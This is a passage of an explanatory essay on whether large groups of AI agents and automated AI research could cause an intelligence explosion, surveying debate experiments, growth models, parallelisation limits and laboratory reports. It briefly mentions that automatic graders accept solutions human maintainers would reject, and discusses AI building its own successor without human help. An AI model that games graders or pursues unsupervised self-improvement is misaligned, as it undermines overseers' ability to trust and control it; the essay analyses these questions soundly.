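A longer discussion gives each agent more text to read, which could itself cause mistakes. Li, Gu and colleagues tested this by adding meaningless filler so that every group had the same amount of text. The algebra scores come from that test, so length alone can't explain the rise and fall. But each subject had only 17 questions, which the researchers ran three times, so the drop from 73 to 65 per cent is a difference of four answers out of 51. The largest fall, when Llama 3.1 lost 27 percentage points on a reasoning subject between one agent and eight, is harder to attribute to chance.

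Whether a group helps also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to *GraphWorkflow 提速 62.5% 后，Agent 蜂群真正要解决的是组织问题* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, groups in the study did as much as 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on some tasks and 70 per cent worse on others. The largest gain was in financial analysis, where agents could look into different questions separately, and the largest losses were in planning tasks, where each step changed what the next one had to be.

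Using a group of agents was much less likely to help once a single agent could already do a task about 45 per cent of the time. Agents working without checks amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a central agent checked their work.

None of these experiments used the best models of late 2026, and several used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which are tiny by current standards. The results for stronger models are mixed. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that stronger models repeat one another more, while Li, Gu and colleagues found that only the larger models gained anything from discussion. Yang and colleagues say it remains open whether their findings apply to larger models, or to agents that use tools and plan over long periods. Instances of current models still share weights, which causes correlated errors, but better models may be much better at dividing up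 work.

### Two million agents without an organiser

MoltBook is a social platform where more than two million AI agents write posts and comment on one another's. For the Superminds Test, Li and colleagues posted 2,158 very difficult questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam on MoltBook and waited for the agents to discuss them.

Almost all of the posts (98.4 per cent) received no comments. The discussions reached the right answer on 0.14 per cent of the questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 per cent correctly on its own. On the 35 questions that drew comments, the discussions reached the right answer three times and Claude alone did so seven times. At least one commenter gave the right answer on four of those questions, so one discussion failed to settle on a correct answer that a commenter had given.

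Li and colleagues then tried easier tasks. They posted 103 primary-school maths problems and scattered the necessary facts among the comments. Agents ignored 93 of the problems, but 11 of their 12 attempts at the others were correct. In another test, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Of the 50 threads, 35 received no replies, and only 6 of the 17 replies in the others continued the count correctly.

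The agents could evidently do primary-school maths, but nobody had given them a reason to. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a company couldn't get good work from a million agents by assigning them tasks and checking the results. It is much stronger evidence against the idea that a large enough population will become collectively intelligent without any organisation.

### Speed or intelligence?

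Even when an organiser divides up a job, some parts have to wait for others. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates this by treating a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are complete. A coordinator starts a new agent on an available step whenever an existing agent runs out of steps that are ready. Chai scores each group by the share of steps it finishes and by the best result among those steps, because someone searching for a good design may not care how many others the agents try.

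Suppose a job has 100 steps of one hour each, and the longest chain of steps that must be done in order is 20 steps long. One agent needs 100 hours. A group might finish in 20, but no number of agents could do it faster, and most of a very large group would have nothing to do.

*Swarm Scaling*, an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, estimates how much groups gain in practice. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 475* that Ord sees a group of agents as another way to get a better answer by using more computing. In one comparison, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well. Each of the four used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the group could finish in about half the time at about double the price.

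Ord describes the shortfall with what economists call the "stepping on toes" parameter, λ. N agents achieve about as much as one agent with N^λ times as many tokens. He estimates that ten agents achieve as much as one agent with three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. If the same rule held for a million agents, they would achieve as much as one agent with roughly 700 to 16,000 times as many tokens.

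On this estimate, returns diminish but have no fixed limit, unlike in the debate experiments. One reason may be that the agents divide up a long job, whereas debating agents all answer the same short question. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks returns could rise as developers learn to coordinate agents, and cites a hack of the company Hugging Face as a case where agents achieved more together than they could have separately.

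The technologist and author Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that adding agents increases speed much more than intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. He finds that the gains measured in experiments on groups are far smaller than those assumed in models that predict an intelligence explosion. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. The economist Philip Trammell also sees limits to how much research can run in parallel.

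Naam says he would have to revise this view if agents became much better at dividing up hard problems, and he admits there is less experimental evidence than he would like. He wants researchers to track how the gains from extra agents change over time. He also treats newly released data from Anthropic as a natural experiment and makes predictions about it, so that the results can count against his view.

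Naam's argument is about copies of a fixed model. The economics writer Noah Smith, in his introduction to Naam's essay, wonders how much it matters while the models themselves keep improving so quickly. If next year's model can come up with an idea on its own that today's model can't, a company doesn't need a million copies of today's model to find it. But Naam's objection is serious for anyone who expects sheer numbers to take AI past humanity. The experiments on small groups support it, although going from 30 agents to a billion is a very large extrapolation.

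### Two large searches

Speed can still determine whether anyone solves a problem at all. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find their Navier–Stokes proof. One agent running day and night would need about a century to do the same 880,000 hours of work, so even if it could eventually have found the proof, nobody would have waited for it.

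It isn't clear how many of the 10,000 agents were necessary. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a hundred agents or with one agent given the same total computing, and a single agent produced most of the results OpenAI released the following month. The problem also suited a large search because mathematicians had several possible routes to explore and Lean could check the final proof. The agents may also have had a head start. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026), researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had taken advantage of leaked research details.

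In the same month, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that he did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The New York Times in *Did Anthropic's AI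 really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

A DNA database is easy to divide among agents because each can search its part without waiting for the others. The 950 agents did about 20,000 hours of searching in less than a day. Mestre questions where the idea for the search came from. If people supplied it, the case shows that many agents can carry out a good plan quickly, but not that they can come up with one.

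### Roles, debate and markets

Some researchers think these experiments miss what makes groups powerful. In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, an essay published in *Science* in March 2026, James Evans and colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways to combine minds, such as language, writing and printing, rather than from better individual brains. This is close to Chollet's view that most human intelligence lies in civilisation, but Evans and colleagues expect AI agents to be part of the next leap, together with people.

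Evans and colleagues find support for this inside single models. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, its written reasoning starts to resemble a conversation between speakers with different views who question and correct one another. They compare it to a town hall transcript. Effective human groups have more structure, with hierarchies, specialists and organised disagreement. Social scientists have studied such structures for a century, but AI developers have made little use of their work.

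Giving agents different roles might help, even if they all have the same weights. In a software project, one agent could write the code, another could look for security holes, and a third could test whether users can understand the program. Each would look for different mistakes. But if a single model's reasoning already includes opposing arguments, the model may get much of this benefit without any copies. That would also fit Bertalanič and Fortuna's finding that agents gained as much from rereading their own work as from debate.

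In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) draw on research about organisations and the philosophy of science. They expect deep breakthroughs to come from groups of AI agents that think in different ways, rather than from one outstanding system. If they are right, a million copies of one model might achieve less than a few dozen models that different developers trained on different data.

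Human groups start with more of this variety. When Anita Woolley and her colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five in 2010, groups whose members took more equal turns speaking tended to do better. Each person has had a different education and career, so a quiet member may know something that nobody else does. Developers can easily make copies of a model take equal turns, but a quiet copy has nothing new to contribute unless it has seen different information.

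Markets offer another way to organise agents, and *Economy of Minds* (2026) considers how they could work. Reid Smith introduced an early version, the Contract Net Protocol, in 1980. One program announces a task, others bid for it, and the first program awards the contract. Bidding can direct work to the best-placed agent without a central planner who knows what every agent can do. The gain should be larger when agents have different tools or information, because identical copies with the same input would all make the same bid.

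Roles can also appear without anyone assigning them. *SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026) discusses an experiment by Pal, Wang and Buehler in which AI agents built technology in a shared simulated world. Some agents became explorers and others builders or maintainers, and they formed small communities linked by a few well-connected members. The group's advantage over unconnected agents was mainly in developing and maintaining many interdependent technologies, and was smaller in finding a single record-breaking design. Collaboration may therefore help AI more with building something like a civilisation than with solving one hard problem.

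The network scientist Petter Holme replied to Evans and colleagues in a friendly but critical blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He points out that groups can also become more stupid, and sees the falling returns to academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't keep growing with group size. Perhaps the forces that make groups smarter and those that make them more stupid now roughly cancel out. If so, people have reached a "wall of stupidity", and AI agents that learned from people would not get much further.

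Holme offers this as a possibility and says nobody knows which story is true. His idea of a wall looks less likely after the mathematical results of autumn 2026, since AI has gone well beyond what the field had managed. But many of those results came from single agents, so they don't show that groups of agents avoid collective stupidity. His stronger objection is that researchers should stop relying on analogies with human society, because future AI agents may have little in common with people. The debate experiments already show one important difference, since 30 people would rarely agree as closely as 30 copies of Qwen2.5.

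Developers are getting better at running large groups of agents. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Wilson Lin (2026) of Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, describes having an older and a newer system of agents build the database program SQLite from scratch. He reports that the newer system's better coordination produced work of similar quality at a fraction of the cost. This improvement was in cost rather than in what the agents could build. The test was also the company's own, and SQLite was a favourable choice because its code is public and models have probably seen it in training.

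In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches management at the Wharton School, says that AI can learn to organise work. He had expected people to design groups of agents as carefully as they would build a company, and says he was wrong. If AI can learn this, experiments in which researchers fix the rules of debate in advance may underestimate what later groups can do. A model in charge of a group could give each copy different sources, tools and instructions, which would make their mistakes less alike. It could also bring in other models when its copies kept failing in the same way.

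## Could AI that does AI research set off a runaway rise in capability?

A large group of AI agents could do AI research and so build better agents. Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more. I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, in which each gain in capability comes faster than the last. But each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. If the difficulty rises faster than the machines' ability to do research, progress slows even when machines do all the research.

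People disagree about how much feedback counts as recursive self-improvement. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to its own improvement, while others reserve it for improvement that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential. OpenAI has reported "early signs" of it, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, but in the loosest sense any AI company whose engineers program with AI could say the same. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask more narrowly whether AI would keep accelerating its own progress if the supply of human researchers and chips stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

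### The growth model

In a report for the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers make AI software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the pair finish in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. Progress switches from slowing to accelerating at the point where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

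Economists write the same idea as an equation, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms and R the amount of research effort. Then

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where dA/dt is the speed at which A improves and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work, which is the "stepping on toes" effect that Toby Ord measured in groups of agents. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then each time A doubles, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth they did before.

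While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with A and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = c × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The table shows these times for β = 1 and a company whose first doubling takes one month.

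| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 | 1.23 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 9 days | 6.5 months |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 5.8 months | 30 months |

With λ at 1.2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. That can't happen, so the equation must stop being true at some point. This kind of growth is called hyperbolic. Genewein and colleagues trace its use in discussions of AI self-improvement to Ray Solomonoff in 1985. They add that in natural, finite systems, friction usually bends the curve into an S shape long before it becomes infinite. The model can therefore show whether progress would speed up at first, but not how far it would go.

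Even in the slower case, with λ at 0.7, software would become about a thousand times as efficient (ten doublings) in two and a half years. At the recent rate of roughly threefold a year, that would take more than six years. Automating AI research could therefore speed up progress greatly without causing an explosion.

### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that it takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to sustain Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They found that farming and medicine also need more researchers than they once did to keep improving at a steady pace. Sceptics often cite this work as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

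It is weaker evidence than it looks. Over those four decades or so, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of almost 5. Chip research became much harder, but chips improved even faster. If better chips had done the research themselves, and nothing else had limited progress, it would have accelerated. Forethought reports similar figures for computing hardware, about 7 over the long run and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though both may be somewhat too high.

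For software, Eth and Davidson compare how fast the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell with how fast the number of researchers grew. Most of their estimates come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning Atari and similar tasks from less data | 1.6 |
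| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of the fields that Epoch AI analysed, but the 90 per cent range for r in that field runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even that estimate doesn't show whether r is above 1. The figure for algorithms in general is rougher. It is a median improvement of 28 per cent a year divided by growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, few of whom were working on algorithms.

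These estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better prompts and tools. They also leave out abilities that older systems didn't have at all. Eth and Davidson think including each could raise r by up to a factor of two, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But researchers made all this progress while their supply of chips was growing, and in the model that supply stops growing. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range with the tipping point in the middle.

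*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which better AI software speeds up chip design, better chips speed up software research, and the extra income pays for more of both. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, even if none would do so separately. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other fields produces a singularity within six years.

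Another Forethought piece, *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration on its own at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The software loop is the least likely to succeed, but it could move fastest because it doesn't require building factories.

### Is today's loop strong enough?

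The simple model assumes that doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom have published other work on the question, replace that assumption with quantities that AI companies could measure. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

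Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, or increase it by about 15 per cent per point.

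In February 2025, programming agents had no clear benefit for engineers. Between then and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. In a survey about a similarly recent model, the company's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, which is too little for a runaway rise. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and they expect the latest points to have raised productivity more than the early ones, so the current gain per point may be higher.

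The conclusion also depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every kind of improvement is counted. If research effort still triples, r rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which the loop would already have passed. But research effort may also have grown faster, which would bring r back down. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI programmers had risen 100-fold in six months. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but it can't yet establish whether the loop is above or below the threshold.

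Ramez Naam is more confident that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. His *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) draws on the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. Part of his evidence comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If 16 points of progress had raised research effort by a factor of 1.6 instead of four, the gain would have been 3 per cent per point, about a fifth of what Cunningham and colleagues say is necessary.

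The number of experiments is a limited measure, because agents might also choose better experiments. Still, AI activity increased enormously while research increased only modestly, which is what we would expect if something other than thinking was holding the research back. Naam also found that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their scores on programming tests had led people to expect. He says he could be wrong, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

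### Research that can't be split up

The computer designer Gene Amdahl described in 1967 how much a job speeds up when more processors share it. If a share s of the work consists of serial steps, which have to wait for one another, and N workers divide the rest, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose 5 per cent of the work in a research project is serial, meaning it can't be split among workers. Twenty workers would finish the project about ten times faster than one, and a thousand would finish it 19.6 times faster. No number of workers could finish it more than 20 times faster, because the serial part takes the same time however many there are.

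The same arithmetic applies when AI does most of a job and people do the rest. If AI does 95 per cent of the tasks instantly and people do the remainder at their usual pace, the work again goes 20 times faster. According to the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), AI's effect on any research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. An AI system that is a thousand times better at the automated tasks may therefore be barely more useful than one that is a hundred times better.

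But the serial share, s, can change. Better tools can replace a slow test with a quick simulation, and if s fell from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the limit would rise from 20 to 100. An intelligence explosion depends on whether the limit rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds limits on parallel research to the growth model. The usual equation allows arbitrarily fast progress if there are enough researchers. Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI and also worked on the Cunningham paper, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

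He calls whatever lets more researchers work usefully at once "parallelization technology". It includes software for coordinating agents and simulators that let many teams test ideas at the same time. Effective research effort is then equal to the research supply or to the amount that this technology can absorb, whichever is smaller. If a company can run ten million AI researchers but can organise only 50,000, the others contribute nothing until coordination improves. What happens after full automation depends on how fast the technology improves:

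- If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual result still holds, and r decides whether there is an explosion.
- If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate once without making it go on rising.

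An explosion on fixed hardware requires an r above 1, but that isn't sufficient, and nobody has estimated the other quantity it depends on. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when additional agents stop helping. The history of past improvements could also help show whether most of them work independently, so that researchers could have found them all at once, or whether each depends on an earlier one, so that they had to come in order.

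There are good replies to Trammell's model, several of which he accepts. AI researchers might be far easier to coordinate than people, because a new instance can start with everything its colleagues know. That could raise the limit so much in one jump that the limit would make no difference for years. Individual instances could also get better at choosing what to study, which would speed up research without adding more of them. The limit applies to discovery but not to production, since a second identical factory doubles the output of robots even though a second identical paper adds nothing to research. An economy of robots that build robots could therefore grow explosively even if research did not.

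*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines a related delay, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, and concludes that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless this generation time rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months to build, and the first four generations improve on their predecessors by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, capability has risen 1,024-fold, and the growth is faster than exponential. But capability is still finite at every date, because only four generations fit into a year. Economic models that treat progress as continuous leave out this delay, and so make a true singularity look easier to reach than it is.

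### Do AI researchers need more chips for experiments?

The most direct reason to doubt the software loop is that AI research is largely experimental. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other training that never reached a public product, and the rest for final training runs. If the number of AI researchers rises tenfold and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a tenth as many chips to test ideas on.

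How much a shortage of chips would slow AI research depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If it can, a company with plenty of AI researchers and few spare chips can still make good progress. If research needs both in fixed proportions, extra researchers are useless without extra chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing to estimate how readily AI companies substituted one for the other. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the results inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow along with the best models. If they must, the same chips can run fewer of them each year.

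Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around the shortage. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. And with a huge supply of careful thinking, researchers could eliminate bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and get more out of the data afterwards.

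Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), by contrast, found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In other words, many discoveries help only with more computing. With research effort tripling each year, those rates give an r of about 0.8 and 0.4, both too low for an explosion. These rates leave out improvements in later training, so they probably understate progress. But they are a reason to doubt any forecast that assumes the past decade's progress would have happened without the enormous growth in computing.

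Training also takes time. The largest runs have taken months, and a successor can't do research until it is trained. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. If training became 30 times more efficient, the company could train a model with ten times as much effective computing in a third of the time. They conclude that training would delay an explosion but not prevent it. But their argument requires training runs to keep getting shorter without limit, the condition that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies as hard to meet.

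The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects all these difficulties to grow together. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models will become central to AI development, but argues that the more agents and computing power a company devotes to a problem, the more it loses to friction and repetition. He expects that progress will, in hindsight, look more linear than exponential.

### Thorstad's objections

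In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that proponents of an intelligence explosion have never met their burden of proof. He says it would be extraordinary for growth to accelerate until machines were vastly more intelligent than people, so the claim needs extraordinary evidence. He adds that ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, that chips are approaching physical limits, and that large increases in computing power have often led to only modest increases in performance.

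The growth model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β, and an r above 1 means that progress is outpacing that difficulty. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger, and economists have since developed it in the work on experiments and parallel research. Physical limits on chips matter less to a feedback loop in software, at least until the software approaches its own limit.

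Thorstad's argument about performance is harder to assess, because it depends on the scale used. In chess, computing power grew exponentially for decades while programs' ratings rose roughly in a straight line. But every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in those odds. Both descriptions are correct, but the feedback loop depends on how much more research a better model gets done, which neither scale measures.

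Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that hyperbolic growth would last. Genewein and colleagues, who take the possibility of superintelligence seriously, agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. But growth wouldn't have to last long to have large effects. Six or seven quick doublings would make software about a hundred times as efficient, letting a company run about a hundred times as many instances on the chips it already had.

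### Would better AI research produce better everything?

Even a working feedback loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The loop depends only on the narrow kind, so AI could become far better at optimising code and scoring well on tests while improving much more slowly at running a hospital.

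Even within AI research, the gains may be uneven. Suppose running a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one. If AI made that process free, the total cost would fall by half and then stop falling. Other improvements have a ceiling. For example, software that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect these limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the next bottleneck.

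In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that no amount of research inside a datacentre would produce general superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed thinks that AI systems mostly become good at what they practise, and that companies lack the data for them to practise most things. Programming is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the work.

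Reed argues that even if future systems need much less data, learning efficiently won't help them when there isn't any. He also doubts that an isolated system could tell whether a simulation it used in place of real data was accurate. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known programming test, so higher scores need not mean better work. He borrows an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek that what customers want becomes known only when they choose between real products, so the information a business needs doesn't exist until someone enters the market.

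Reed's argument is weakest on learning on the job. People who start an unfamiliar job have no data on it either, and they manage because they are good at learning. An AI research programme might produce a system that learns new work as quickly as a person does, and its owner could then send out a million copies and pool what they learned. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But developers already have thousands of games, programs and sciences they could use, and it is hard to see why a method that worked on all of those would fail everywhere else.

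Reed's premise of isolation also doesn't describe today's companies, whose models already work for huge numbers of customers. If real-world experience is the bottleneck, these companies are well placed to collect it, though their customers might refuse to share the most valuable parts. His argument is therefore most useful against the scenario in which a secret project emerges after a year with a machine that can do everything. The AI successes of autumn 2026 fit his view quite well, since they came in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer without real-world testing.

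### What the laboratories report

METR's November 2026 report on research-related capabilities found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it estimated that they were doubling about every seven months, or growing slightly over threefold a year. This acceleration could come from AI doing research, but spending on chips and training also rose over the same period, and the measure can't separate their effects.

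Anthropic's progress is estimated to have roughly doubled in speed. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, but described that figure as substantially uncertain. On those figures, AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

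Even if the estimate is right, a speed-up of 1.7 isn't an explosion. AI could make research permanently faster while r stayed below 1. Progress would then jump to a higher speed and slow down as ideas got harder to find. A speed-up that kept growing after spending on chips and people had levelled off would be evidence of an explosion, but spending has not levelled off.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. If Claude had done its 26 per cent instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, Amdahl's formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true speed-up could be higher. Claude's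 share has risen quickly, and at 90 per cent the same formula would give a tenfold speed-up.

Other company figures are more dramatic but are weaker evidence of how much AI speeds up research. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that each engineer's daily code contribution had risen to more than 45 times its 2024 level. If research had sped up by that much, Anthropic would be doing a year's worth of 2024 work in about eight days. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, and people tend to overestimate this. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks with AI, although the tools have improved a great deal since then.

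A better test is whether AI makes good research decisions. Anthropic compared its researchers' choices about what to do next with the choices Claude would have made. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude's choice was better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Many sceptics expect choosing well to be the part of research that people keep longest, so this may matter more than the amount of code.

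Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing and investment. Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

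These statements could both be true. In the growth model, steady progress takes increasing research effort as ideas get harder to find. If AI supplies the extra effort, it is a major factor in every gain, but the trend is still a straight line. According to Naam, Anthropic has similarly said that it considers more powerful AI essential for maintaining its current pace. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using the term in its loosest sense, or the company's view may have changed.

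Forecasts have shifted towards faster progress, but not as far as an explosion in capability. In August 2025, before most of these reports, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely it was that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Anthropic itself considers it most likely that AI will keep speeding up software engineering while people remain in control of research.

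AI companies could narrow the disagreement by publishing what they already know. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of their research budgets the companies spend on running AI researchers, and only uncertain estimates of how much computing the companies' models have taken to train since 2024. They also suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much faster their work could go with twice as many researchers, with twice as many chips, and with both.

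## How much computing power could there be?

Computing power can't grow forever, even though the equations for an intelligence explosion can run to infinity. Every computer uses energy, takes up space and needs time to pass signals between its parts, and physics limits all three. Limits on power supplies, chip production and investment will slow the growth of computing long before it reaches those physical limits.

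### The ultimate limits

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information, a single 0 or 1:

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature the result is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Erasing a bit takes energy because information can't vanish. When a computer resets a bit to 0, the record of its previous value passes into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

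Energy also limits speed, because a physical system with more energy can change faster. Hans Bremermann argued in 1962 that a computer of mass m can process at most

m × c² / h bits per second

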